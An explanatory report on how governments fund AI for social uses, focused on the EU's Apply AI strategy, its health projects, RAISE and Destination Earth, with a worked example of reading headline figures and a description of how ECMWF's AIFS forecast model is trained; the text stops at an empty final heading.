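# Public funding of AI for health, climate and development in the EU, the US and other countries

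## How a government directs money to a social use of AI

Governments support artificial intelligence (AI) in health, climate and development work through research grants, time on public supercomputers, shared data, prizes, purchases and foreign aid. They spend much less than private investors do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US federal spending on AI at about $20.4 billion for the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025.

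Grants made up $15.9 billion of the federal total. In 2024 nearly four-fifths of the grant money came from the health department and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research. But the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of that year's spending on contracts and similar agreements. None of these figures isolates social uses. A health department grant probably funds a health project, but a National Science Foundation grant may fund pure mathematics.

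Most governments that fund AI also have a national AI strategy, a document in which ministers set out their aims for the technology. The strategy usually does not authorize anyone to spend money. A separate series of decisions determines where the money goes, and someone can redirect it at each step.

### AI for good and public-interest AI

"AI for good" means using AI to address social or environmental problems such as poor health, climate change or poverty. People apply the label to their own projects, and there is no agreed test for it. Both a university team that maps flood risk and a software company with one charity among its customers can use it.

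"Public-interest AI" is a stricter concept. The makers or owners of such AI justify it by its benefit to the public and are accountable to that public for it. A demanding version of the concept sets five conditions. The people responsible must give public reasons for the system, and profit must not be the main one. The system must serve equality, or at least not damage it. The people it affects must take part in its design. The data and software must meet technical standards for accuracy, privacy and security. Outsiders must be able to check the results.

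A publicly owned AI system can still violate people's rights. From 2014 to 2019 the Dutch social affairs ministry ran SyRI, a system that pooled records from many agencies to flag likely benefit and tax fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Judges in The Hague stopped it in February 2020. They accepted that catching fraud serves the public but found that the system violated the right to private life.

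A harder case is a private firm that sells hospitals software to predict which patients will miss an appointment and book a second patient into the same slot. Fewer slots go to waste and the waiting list shortens, so the firm can fairly call its product AI for good. Whether it is also public-interest AI depends on how it affects different patients and how the hospital oversees it. Suppose that patients without a car, or with unpredictable shifts, miss more appointments. Software that has learned this will double-book them more often, and they will wait longer whenever both patients turn up. In response, the hospital could publish its reasons for buying the tool, compare waiting times across groups of patients, give patients and booking clerks a say in the rules, and keep the right to inspect the model and cancel the contract. With those terms, there is a good case for calling the tool public-interest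 AI rather than just AI for good, though some people would still refuse that label to any product that exists mainly to make money.

People use the term "public-interest AI" more loosely than these definitions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* describes three overlapping current meanings: giving universities and civil society the means to build their own systems, "AI for good" projects, and making existing systems less biased. In Züger's (2024) *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker*, the two professors see a risk that the term becomes a marketing label, because the goals of for-profit companies do not match those of public-interest AI. The difference between the looser and stricter meanings matters to a funder because an applicant can state a social aim in one paragraph of a proposal, whereas access for auditors has to go into the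 terms of the grant or contract.

### From strategy to award

A health minister who wants AI to find cancers earlier can, with the cabinet's agreement, put that aim into a national strategy. The next minister can drop it, usually without a vote. US policy changed this way in early 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and issued its own order to remove regulatory constraints.

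Next the finance ministry decides whether to ask for money, how much, and for which department. Many AI strategies never get a separate budget. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 EU member states had a national AI strategy, but only 12 had a dedicated budget with specific allocations, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries that collects data on policy.) The others paid for AI through individual ministries' projects or wider digital programmes, which makes it much harder to trace how much went to each aim.

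A budget is only a request until the legislature passes an appropriation, the decision that lets an agency spend a given amount. In the United States, Congress writes its own spending bills and can provide more or less than the president asked for. In Canada and the United Kingdom, the government normally has the votes to pass its budget, so parliament tends to approve a plan that the finance ministry has approved. The EU's yearly budget needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

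Officials at the funding agency then write a call for proposals, a published invitation to apply for grants on stated topics and terms. They turn the minister's broad aim into specific terms by deciding who is eligible, how large a grant can be, whether a company must take part and whether the results must be open to all. A call on "AI for medical imaging" will attract computer-vision laboratories, while a call on "earlier diagnosis in rural clinics" with the same budget will attract family doctors and public health researchers. Few outsiders read the drafts, but this step probably does more than any other to determine which social purposes the money serves.

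Outside experts review and score the proposals, and they influence what gets funded by how they weigh novelty against usefulness. Computer scientists may prefer a new method to a careful trial of an old one, while clinicians may prefer the trial, so the agency also influences which projects get funded when it picks the reviewers.

Agency managers make the award and can pass over a high-scoring proposal to balance regions or topics. Depending on the terms, they may later suspend or end the grant. A signed award creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, and Stanford HAI counts these obligations for the United States. European contract data are weaker because many contracts fall under framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum for future purchases. The published number is often that maximum, and actual spending can be far lower.

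The recipients are the last people to change the direction of the money. A cancer research team that waits a year for hospital records may switch to a public set of images and write a paper on methods instead. The university meets its obligations, but no patient benefits. Funders can guard against this with staged payments and progress reviews, but governments know little about what recipients do with the money. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the impact of AI within government itself. More than half of EU member states told the OECD that they had evaluated their AI strategies, but relatively few had published the results.

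### The forms the money takes

A research grant pays a named team for a fixed period to do work it has proposed. Grants are the most common instrument in the United States, where Stanford HAI's data include 22,364 AI-related awards from 2013 to 2024. The median award was $304,000, and a few very large ones raised the average to $710,100. Grants suit questions with uncertain answers because the funder can back many attempts at once. They are a poor way to maintain something like a flood-warning model, which needs staff and data for as long as people rely on it, because a grant ends after a few years.

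Some funders pay for institutes, each a single organisation that works on one theme with funding committed for several years. The director chooses most of the projects after the award, so the government gives up some control in return for continuity and trained people. An institute can also maintain a partnership with a hospital or a weather service between projects, which a team on a single grant often cannot.

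Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and a government can grant it in place of cash. The committee that allocates the computing time then decides which social uses go ahead. Stanford HAI counted 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2018 and 44 in 2025. In Denmark, the state's export and investment fund financed a company that operates Gefion, a supercomputer open to public- and private-sector researchers. Computing time is most useful to teams that already have engineers and data, and a rural health charity with neither gains nothing from it.

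Data infrastructure means collecting, cleaning and linking data and deciding who may use it. The European Health Data Space, an EU framework for sharing health data, is an example. This spending is hard to defend in a budget round because the benefit is spread over many later projects that nobody can name in advance. A government directs the money to a social use by choosing which data to include. If the records come only from large city hospitals, the models researchers train on them may work poorly elsewhere.

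With a prize, the funder names a target and pays whoever reaches it, after the work is done. Contestants cover their own costs until then, and well-funded teams can afford to lose. The reward can also be something other than money. For example, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) plans a drug discovery challenge whose winner would receive computing time and advice on reaching the market.

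In public purchasing, a hospital or ministry buys a system and specifies what it must do. This is the funding instrument closest to use, because the buyer has a current problem and will notice if the product fails. Purchasing can also bind a private supplier to public-interest conditions, as with the scheduling tool. Governments are less ready to buy AI than to fund it. In the OECD's survey, 32 of 36 countries funded AI in government in some form, 15 of them with dedicated money, but only 21 gave public bodies central help with buying it. US agencies also use Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible deals outside the ordinary purchasing rules. Their median value was almost $1 million, against about $150,000 for an ordinary contract.

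Several countries combine grants and purchasing by funding public bodies to try out AI. Denmark supported 40 such projects with about €26 million, an average of €650,000 each. Türkiye pairs public institutions, as users, with technology firms or research organisations, as developers, and climate is one of its five priorities. It funded 41 projects with about €4 million over three years, an average of less than €100,000 each.

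A government can fund work in another country through official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid that meets the OECD's definition of support for developing countries. Control is more divided than with any domestic instrument because the donor's ministry sets the theme, a contractor, charity or UN agency runs the project, and the host government decides whether its clinics or schools will take part. The people who use the result can't vote in the donor country, so the donor can cut such a project with little political risk.

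### Reading a headline figure

The headline figure, the total that a government announces, may combine new money, old money and money that ministers hope companies will add. In an invented example, a government announces 1,000 million for "AI for society" over five years. Of this, 400 million was already in the budgets of existing programmes, and 300 million is expected investment from private firms. Of the remaining 300 million, half goes to industry and half to universities, hospitals and public bodies. The second half is split equally among five themes, including health and climate, so each theme receives 30 million over the five years.

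| Step | Change | What is left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | | 1,000 over five years |
| Take off money already in budgets | −400 | 600 over five years |
| Take off expected private money | −300 | 300 over five years |
| Spread over five years | ÷ 5 | 60 a year |
| Take off the share for industry | −30 | 30 a year |
| Keep one theme of five | ÷ 5 | 6 a year |

The yearly health and climate calls are worth 6 million each. If a grant is 1.5 million over three years, each call funds four teams at 500,000 a year each. With 40 applicants, one in ten succeeds. Over the five years, health research outside industry gets 30 million of new money, which is 3% of the headline figure.

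The 400 million in the second line of the table is mobilised money, meaning funds steered to a new purpose from existing programmes. A health team can still apply for it. Including it, and dividing it by the same rules, raises the yearly health call from 6 million to 14 million, enough for nine grants. The larger sum is the right one for a team looking for funds, but the smaller one is right for judging whether the government has increased its effort, because mobilised money comes out of whatever the existing programmes would otherwise have supported. Private money, by contrast, may never arrive, and a company that does invest will choose its own projects.

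Real announcements need the same treatment. The EU's target of at least €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030 combines public and private spending, and the European Commission's later figure of around €1 billion for applying AI is money drawn from existing programmes. Outsiders often cannot fill in every line of the table. In May, the European Commission (2026) reported that it had worked with the OECD to develop a method for estimating public and private AI investment in each member state, which a planned AI Observatory will use.

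### The spread of national strategies

Canada's 2017 AI strategy was among the first. *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Finance Canada, 2017) announced that the year's budget "proposes to provide $125 million" through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds scientists across institutions. The money was for research chairs, graduate training and collaboration between the AI centres in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton. Ministers spoke of jobs and investment, and the announcement set no target for health or climate. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the second phase turned to helping businesses develop and use AI. The money for this phase moved slowly. The 2021 budget committed more than $443 million, but the phase did not launch until June 2022 (Government of Canada,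 2024). A public-benefit mission, which starts with health, came only with the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2026.

Other governments followed quickly. The EU launched its Coordinated Plan on AI in 2018, and the plan now names health, climate and environment, and agriculture among the sectors where member states should apply AI. In May 2019 OECD countries adopted common principles for AI. According to Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles*, when the OECD first reviewed how governments were carrying out the principles, national strategies were still relatively new and governments funded research institutes and projects mainly through grants.

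In March 2025 the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), an online database, held over 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU. Its replacement, the Policy Navigator, opened with over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The OECD still gave the number of jurisdictions and organisations as "more than 80" after Canada launched its latest strategy in June 2026. The list includes both that strategy and a Turkish tool for marking exam answers, so its total is not a count of strategies. Part of the growth in initiatives came with the redesign.

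More than half of the new AI strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI, which uses data from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Countries that recently published strategies include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. The data show only whether a strategy has been published, and Stanford HAI advises reading them as a sign of policy intent, not progress.

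## The EU's Apply AI strategy and its health projects

On 8 October 2025 the European Commission published its Apply AI strategy, which aims to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. Only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI at the time. The strategy has no budget of its own, so the Commission is "mobilising around EUR 1 billion" from existing programmes.

The strategy covers the public sector and ten sectors that the Commission classes as industrial. Healthcare and pharmaceuticals come first on the list. The others are robotics; manufacturing, engineering and construction; defence, security and space; transport, including carmaking; telecoms; energy; climate and environment; farming and food; and culture and media. The plans for climate and environment include an open-source model of the Earth system.

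Under the strategy's non-binding "AI first" policy, organisations in all the sectors it covers should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision, and weigh its risks along with its benefits. For example, a hospital with a long queue for scans would consider whether software could help to read them, as well as whether to hire another radiologist.

The other principle is to "buy European", which the European Commission promotes particularly for public bodies, with a focus on open-source software. The Commission reasons that public bodies that buy European products give young European firms the customers they need to grow.

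### Where the billion comes from

The Commission names four programmes as the main sources of funding. Horizon Europe pays for research and is worth €93.5 billion, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). Digital Europe helps organisations adopt digital technology, and in some calls it covers only half the cost. EU4Health supports health systems, and Creative Europe supports culture and media.

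Split equally among the eleven sectors, €1 billion comes to about €91 million each, or a little over €3 million per sector for each of the 27 member states. But the average is a poor guide to what health will get, because the strategy has no breakdown by sector and some of its measures, such as training courses and help for small firms, belong to no single sector. Each programme also has its own purpose, so a manufacturer can't use EU4Health money to automate a factory, for example. The Commission doesn't say over how many years it will spend the €1 billion. If the spending covers 2026 and 2027, the average falls to about €45 million per sector a year.

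Some calls also mix sectors. *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster in Apply AI prioritised sectors*, on the Commission's research project database CORDIS, describes a Horizon Europe call that covers drug development, aerospace and telecoms. The share for medicines depends on which proposals win. In January 2026 the Commission opened a larger call, worth €221.8 million. It covers work for the Apply AI strategy as well as robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026), so only part of its value should be counted as funding for the strategy.

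### The data and computing behind the health projects

The strategy's three main health projects are a network of AI-powered screening centres, a network of expertise on using AI in hospitals, and a drug discovery challenge. They rely, to different degrees, on the European Health Data Space and the AI Factories.

The Health Data Space is a set of EU rules and technical links for health records. One part lets patients and doctors use records across borders. Another part, which matters most for AI, covers the reuse of records for purposes such as research. A research team applies to a national body for a permit, analyses records inside a secure computing system, and takes out only results that identify nobody. The HealthData@EU network connects the national bodies, so a team can seek data from several countries.

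The regulation behind the Health Data Space took effect in March 2025, but most of the rules on reuse are due to apply only from March 2029. A three-year project that starts in early 2027 will run for about two years before then, and during that time it will need data that hospitals share under other arrangements. Cancer Image Europe already helps by connecting collections of cancer scans, and the Genomic Data Infrastructure does the same for genetic data. EU4Health has also offered €14.4 million for biotech projects that use the Health Data Space, according to *EU4H-2026-Call for proposals for health data for biotech innovation*, a notice from the Barcelona research institute IRSJD, but that call has closed.

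AI Factories are centres that give researchers and companies technical help and computing time on public supercomputers. The supercomputers belong to EuroHPC JU, a joint body through which the EU and participating countries fund them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists health among the fields the centres serve, along with manufacturing, climate and finance.

EuroHPC already supplies computing time for medical work. According to EuroHPC JU's *Big data, bigger compute, smarter radiology*, the start-up Radium uses the Leonardo supercomputer to build large models for medical imaging, which it hopes will help radiologists work faster and detect disease more accurately. This success story, published by the organisation that supplied the computer, shows that a small health company can get access, but the benefit to patients is still unproven.

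### The screening centres

The Commission is creating its network of "AI-powered advanced screening centres" mostly by signing up existing clinics. In February 2026 it invited healthcare organisations already using or preparing to use AI to join by 10 April. The European Commission's *Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026) asked for organisations that work on the prevention, early detection or diagnosis of cancer or heart disease. By November the network had almost 350 members, from every EU country.

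So far the members have mainly exchanged experience. At their second meeting, held online on 28 October 2026, they discussed a plan for three working groups: one on cancer, one on cardiovascular disease, and one on regulation, ethics and trust. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* lists case studies, recommendations and checklists among the expected results, and describes the meeting as a step from community-building to a more operational phase. The count of 350 members is therefore a poor measure of how many patients have had an AI-assisted scan because of the strategy.

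Funding for screening itself comes from a separate Digital Europe call, which opened in April 2026 and closed on 1 October. It offers €9 million for two projects of about three years each, according to the European Commission's *Info Day on digital health topics under the DIGITAL Europe Programme* (2026). Each project will install cloud-based AI systems that help doctors read medical images and prioritise urgent cases. Participating hospitals will join the wider network and share their results. The projects will also use Cancer Image Europe and HealthData@EU, so this part of the strategy depends heavily on shared data and less on the AI Factories, because running a trained model takes far less computing than training one.

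EU evaluations usually take several months, so the two winners are unlikely to start before 2027.

The call's 50% funding rate is hard to reconcile with its social aims. A €4.5 million grant covers half of a €9 million project, and the participants have to fund the rest. The Commission wants the projects to improve access to screening in underserved regions, but hospitals there often have the least money to contribute. A large university hospital or a software company could cover the shortfall, and would then have more say over where the system is used.

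The other is the restriction to European algorithms. If a hospital in rural Romania found that an American or Korean system missed fewer tumours in its patients, this call would not pay for it. The restriction does not harm patients if a European product is as good, but a hospital can only know that after comparing them.

According to *Apply AI*, a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the call's projects should produce clinical, organisational and cost data from real medical settings. Such data would be useful. Three years is long enough to measure how quickly radiologists report on scans and how many findings they miss, but it is probably too short to show whether fewer people die. A higher detection rate is not enough to show that a programme works, because earlier detection can also do harm when it leads to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused symptoms.

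A second Digital Europe topic, on AI that combines several kinds of data in cancer imaging, had a deadline of 3 March 2026, according to the Democritus University of Thrace's *Call for proposals 2025*. The call document, the European Commission's *AI Continent* (2025), is dated 9 October 2025, one day after the Commission published the strategy. Officials must have prepared most of the call before the strategy came out, as is often the case with money that a strategy is said to mobilise.

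### The expertise network and a larger heart project

Hospitals need advice on AI because a system can fail outside the places that supplied its training data, for example where a different brand of scanner is used. The strategy's network of expertise is meant to produce guidelines on testing a system locally before use and monitoring it afterwards.

Compass AI, which the Commission had already cited in the strategy as groundwork for the screening centres, now fills this role. It needs little from the AI Factories, since advice and monitoring take little computing. The Health Data Space matters more, because data from several countries would let hospitals see whether a tool works better for some groups of patients than for others.

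The largest health award to emerge by late 2026 is the European Cardiovascular Health Data and AI Network, or CHAIN, which started in October with EU4Health money. It also deals with the problem of getting AI into hospitals, but the Commission presents it as part of a different plan, the EU's Safe Hearts Plan against heart disease. The European Society of Cardiology leads 53 partners from 20 countries, including hospitals, universities, technology companies, health ministries and patient organisations. CHAIN's *United for Healthier Hearts* puts the award at €20 million. Spread evenly, that is about €377,000 per partner over three years, enough for perhaps one or two staff.

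CHAIN will connect hospitals, data centres and disease registries so that researchers can test AI tools on data from many places. It will test this approach on six uses of AI across 13 countries. Tools that pass will go into a European repository, each with an "AI Passport" that records its performance, safety and suitability for clinical use (*European initiative to accelerate AI uptake in cardiovascular care*, 2026). A hospital could use the passport to check whether anyone has tested a product on patients like its own. The passports would provide some of the outside scrutiny that public-interest AI requires, provided they include poor results and people other than the developer can check them.

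### The drug discovery challenge

The third health project, the drug discovery challenge, targets diseases that have resisted treatment, such as Alzheimer's disease and certain cancers. The winner would receive computing time from the AI Factories. Neither the strategy nor the European Commission's *AI for better health*, a later summary of the health projects, specifies a date, a budget or an amount of computing time for the competition. It seems not to have opened by late 2026.

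A similar competition without a health aim, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, did open in February 2026. It will support one project to train a large European model, and the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents it as a way to develop "sovereign" AI. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The winner can use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT.

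Compute makes more sense as a prize for that competition than for drug discovery. Training a large model takes computing time above all. A drug team can use compute to search millions of molecules for ones that might bind to a target in the body, but it then needs chemists, laboratory tests and clinical trials. The trials usually cost far more than the computing. A winner with a promising molecule would still have to find an investor or a drug company to pay for the trials, which may be why the prize includes advice on reaching the market. The prize also comes too late for a team that needs compute to find a good candidate.

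Drug discovery also depends on data that no single company has much reason to maintain. In October 2026 the Commission set aside €65 million from Horizon Europe for open databases on genes, proteins and published findings. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that €19 million of this is for GENCODE, a reference source on genes. Some of these databases rely on short-term grants. The money may help drug researchers more than a prize would, because every team can use the databases, including those that would not have won. Patient records from the Health Data Space could also help by showing whether people who take an existing medicine for one disease are less likely to develop another.

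| Health-related funding | Programme | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image screening, two projects | Digital Europe | €9 million | Applications closed 1 October |
| CHAIN, heart disease | EU4Health | €20 million | Started in October |
| Health data for biotech | EU4Health | €14.4 million | Applications closed |
| Open biotech databases | Horizon Europe | €65 million | Three grants planned |
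| Drug discovery challenge | Not announced | Computing time and advice | Apparently not open |

The first three rows add up to about €43 million, less than half of the €91 million average. Adding the databases brings the total to about €108 million, above the average. Both totals leave out the cancer imaging topic and whatever health teams win from the mixed calls. Only the €9 million screening call has "Apply AI" in its title, so how much health has received from the strategy depends largely on which existing programmes one counts as part of it.

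### RAISE and AI for science

On the same day as Apply AI, the Commission published a companion plan, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). Its main project is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised a "CERN for AI" in 2024, a reference to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAISE is the Commission's attempt to keep that promise, but it is a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory. It links existing research groups and helps them get funding, data and computing time. One half of its work is research to improve AI, and the other is the use of AI in other sciences.

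When the Commission launched the pilot phase in November 2025, it gave RAISE €107 million from Horizon Europe. Science|Business listed the planned calls that week:

- €30 million for large AI models in areas such as materials science and climate change
- €32 million for laboratory automation
- €30 million for doctoral training
- €28 million for networks of laboratories in materials science, agriculture and environmental science
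- €3 million towards a secretariat

The listed amounts add up to €123 million, so at least one item probably falls outside the pilot's €107 million. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) puts funding for the laboratory networks and doctoral training at €75 million, compared with €58 million in the list.

The Commission's first example of what RAISE might achieve was better cancer treatment. But health is not among the subjects named in that list, and the 2026 call for a laboratory network is for materials science, according to GOV.SI's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, a Slovenian government document. Cancer researchers may still benefit from doctoral training, automation or computing time, but in the pilot phase they will have to compete for general funds.

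Horizon Europe sets aside €600 million, more than five times the pilot's budget, for computing time on "AI gigafactories", which would be far bigger than the AI Factories. These centres do not exist yet, and the EU only opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion was committed. The rest depends largely on money that has not yet arrived. Stan also notes that the chips will be American, so even a European-owned centre will depend on foreign suppliers.

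University leaders at the launch mostly liked the idea of RAISE and asked for more money, but others doubted that it was a coherent plan. Nathan Benaich, who runs an AI investment firm, said after three sessions on RAISE that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms", and called EU investment in AI 10 to 100 times too small. Benaich's firm would probably gain from more public spending on AI, but Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association also found the plan unclear, saying that RAISE could still be "anything to anybody". Jørgensen argued that some fields lack data, others computing power, and others trained people, so a general offer of AI resources may miss what a given field needs.

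Slow funding is a more serious problem for AI than for most subjects. Science|Business reported that some RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, because the calls belong to Horizon Europe's 2026–27 programme. A team could then begin work four years after the strategy, with a plan based on outdated models. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that Horizon projects already under way had little freedom to change course after ChatGPT appeared. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, wants to let scientists change their plans mid-project.

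RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission began to recruit scientists for an advisory board, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) reported. In October the Commission added a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge money, computing time, software or data. The first to sign up included the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the drug company Sanofi, Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), each pledge must show lasting support for science beyond the donor's direct commercial interests. That will be hard to judge, because a free software licence helps a laboratory today but may turn it into a paying customer later. The Commission plans to review the pledges every year.

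### Public benefit or industrial policy

The Commission argues that a stronger AI industry and better public services go together, and there is a good case for this in health. Hospitals need someone to update their software, fix faults and answer support calls, and a company with paying customers is more likely to do that than a university team whose grant has ended. Public money can pay for clinical tests that a small company could not afford, and patients benefit if the tests expose a bad product. A trade dispute or a change of ownership could also cut off service to a hospital that relies on a foreign supplier.

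The Commission has some evidence from biotechnology, an older field. Its *Securing Europe's biotech lead* (August 2026) examined 154 health biotechnology projects that had received €1.08 billion in total. It gives two reasons for such funding, new medicines and a competitive economy, and concludes that the projects are "already delivering". But the Commission is assessing its own programme, and most of these projects were not about AI. The review also cannot show whether the same money would have done more for patients if health had been the only aim.

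The opposing argument is that social aims are being recast as industrial policy. A critic can accept that companies will make money from medical AI and still object to competitiveness deciding which projects get funded. "Buy European" makes a supplier's location count alongside the quality of its product. "AI first" can steer managers towards software even when their hospital needs nurses or scanners more. Some valuable work, such as research on a cheap, out-of-patent drug, has no commercial future because any company can sell the drug once someone else has paid to show that it works.

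The wording of the calls gives this criticism some support. The call that joins medicines with aerospace and telecoms describes all three as strategic sectors and stresses their competitiveness. In November 2026 the Commission opened €297 million of Horizon Europe calls under the heading of "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. One topic supports AI for low- and middle-income countries, but the Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* specifies AI solutions "developed in Europe". A clinic in Kenya might get a useful tool this way, but a Kenyan company with a better one would need a European partner or another funder.

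The EU's legal powers explain part of this emphasis. National governments have kept most of the power to run hospitals and decide what treatment to pay for, while the EU has more authority over research, trade and the single market. If the Commission wants to improve cancer care, it can therefore fund a study or help a company sell across borders much more easily than it can hire radiologists.

The criticism is strongest for the screening call, where the preference for European algorithms could directly affect which system a patient gets. It is weaker for CHAIN and Compass AI, because their main products are tests, guidelines and shared evidence, which a hospital could use to reject a European system as well as to buy one. Both projects also fall within health policy, and EU4Health, which funds CHAIN, is a programme whose purpose is health.

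That programme may not continue under the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would replace EU4Health, Digital Europe and LIFE, the EU's environment programme. Horizon Europe would remain a separate research programme, closely linked to the fund. The Commission wants to expand RAISE after 2027 and to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. It also plans a large project on forms of AI beyond today's language models. If the European Parliament and the member states accept the fund as proposed, a successor to CHAIN could still get money, but it would have to apply to a fund set up to make European industry more competitive.

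## Destination Earth and public AI for weather and climate

The Apply AI strategy's main climate project, an open-source AI model of the Earth system, is part of an older EU project called Destination Earth, which began in December 2021 and aims to build a digital twin of the planet by 2030. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that its operators keep updating with data and use to test what would happen under given conditions.

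### The twins and their budget

Destination Earth has two twins so far. The first covers extreme weather over the coming days. A wind farm operator could use it to estimate how an approaching storm will affect output, for example. The second simulates decades of climate to help governments adapt to change. In *Destination Earth*, the Commission official Gross (2025) compares this twin's 5 km grid with the 100 km grid in the UN climate panel's 2021 report. A 100 km square can hold Paris and a good deal of farmland. The same area holds 400 of the smaller squares, which can show how much hotter the city gets.

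The climate twin can also replay a past event in a different climate. In one experiment, modellers simulated the 2019 Paris heatwave under the climate conditions of 1950, 2019 and 2049, when the world may be 2°C warmer, and kept the large-scale weather close to that of the 2019 event. Because the weather pattern is the same in each run, the difference in temperature shows how much the climate contributes. A city could use the result to decide how much heat its hospitals must withstand, but not to estimate how often such heat will occur, because the method assumes that the weather pattern occurs.

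Three organisations share the work under the Commission's lead, according to *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* (ECMWF, 2026). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting body, builds the digital twins and the software that runs them. EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, runs the data store, and the European Space Agency (ESA) runs the platform where people access the data and tools. More than 100 other organisations take part, some of them on small, specific jobs. For example, ECMWF's list of contracts (2026) includes just under €100,000 for the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre to study whether digital twins of geophysical hazards are ready for use.

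The Digital Europe programme has provided about €500 million in all, according to Gross. The first phase of Destination Earth lasted until mid-June 2024 and the second for the next two years. Agence Europe reported that ESA would get €47.9 million for its part of the second phase. The third phase runs until June 2028, and ESA (2025) describes it as the last phase of implementation. The digital twin of the whole Earth is not due until 2030, so its completion will probably depend on the next EU budget.

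The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) allocates €120 million to Destination Earth for 2025 to 2027. About €84 million of this is for 2027, based on the yearly budget lines that appear to cover the programme. If the €500 million covers all three phases, about €380 million went to earlier work. Not all of the money is AI funding, because both twins are mainly physics simulations.

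### How an AI model learns to forecast

For more than seventy years, forecasters have relied on computers that solve equations for how air and heat move. ECMWF first estimates the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis, by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). A supercomputer then applies the equations at every point of a three-dimensional grid to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date.

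An AI weather model replaces the equations with patterns it has learned from past weather. ECMWF's version is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) sets out how its developers trained the current model:

1. They took a record of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2022 and divided it into six-hour steps.
2. They gave the model the atmosphere at two successive steps, and the model predicted the next one.
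3. A program measured how far the prediction was from the record and slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It did this 300,000 times.
4. They repeated the process 7,900 times on ECMWF's analyses from 2018 to 2024, because real forecasts start from such analyses.

AIFS starts from the latest analysis and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next, and 60 steps produce a 15-day forecast.

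How a program measures a model's error has a large effect on what the model learns. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A model that picks a town has a squared error of 0 in both towns if it is right and 400 in both if it is wrong, or 200 on average. A model that forecasts 10 mm for both has a squared error of only 100 in each, although neither town will get 10 mm. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first AI models tended to produce fields that were too smooth and lacked the small-scale features of real weather.

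ECMWF's ensemble version makes many slightly different forecasts instead of one, and its developers trained it with a different kind of score. In simplified form:

score = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

Lower scores are better. If half of a large ensemble puts the 20 mm on one town and half on the other, the score for each town is 10 − 5 = 5. If every forecast gives each town 10 mm, the score is 10, and if every forecast puts the 20 mm on the same town, the score is also 10 on average. The model therefore scores best when its ensemble includes both possible storms at full strength.

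The developers of AIFS do not program the laws of motion into it, although they do impose a few limits, such as no negative rainfall. A model of this kind can have good forecast scores and still misrepresent the physics. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that the first version misrepresented the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The second version corrected this, but the correction did not directly improve the forecast scores.

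### ERA5 and the private models

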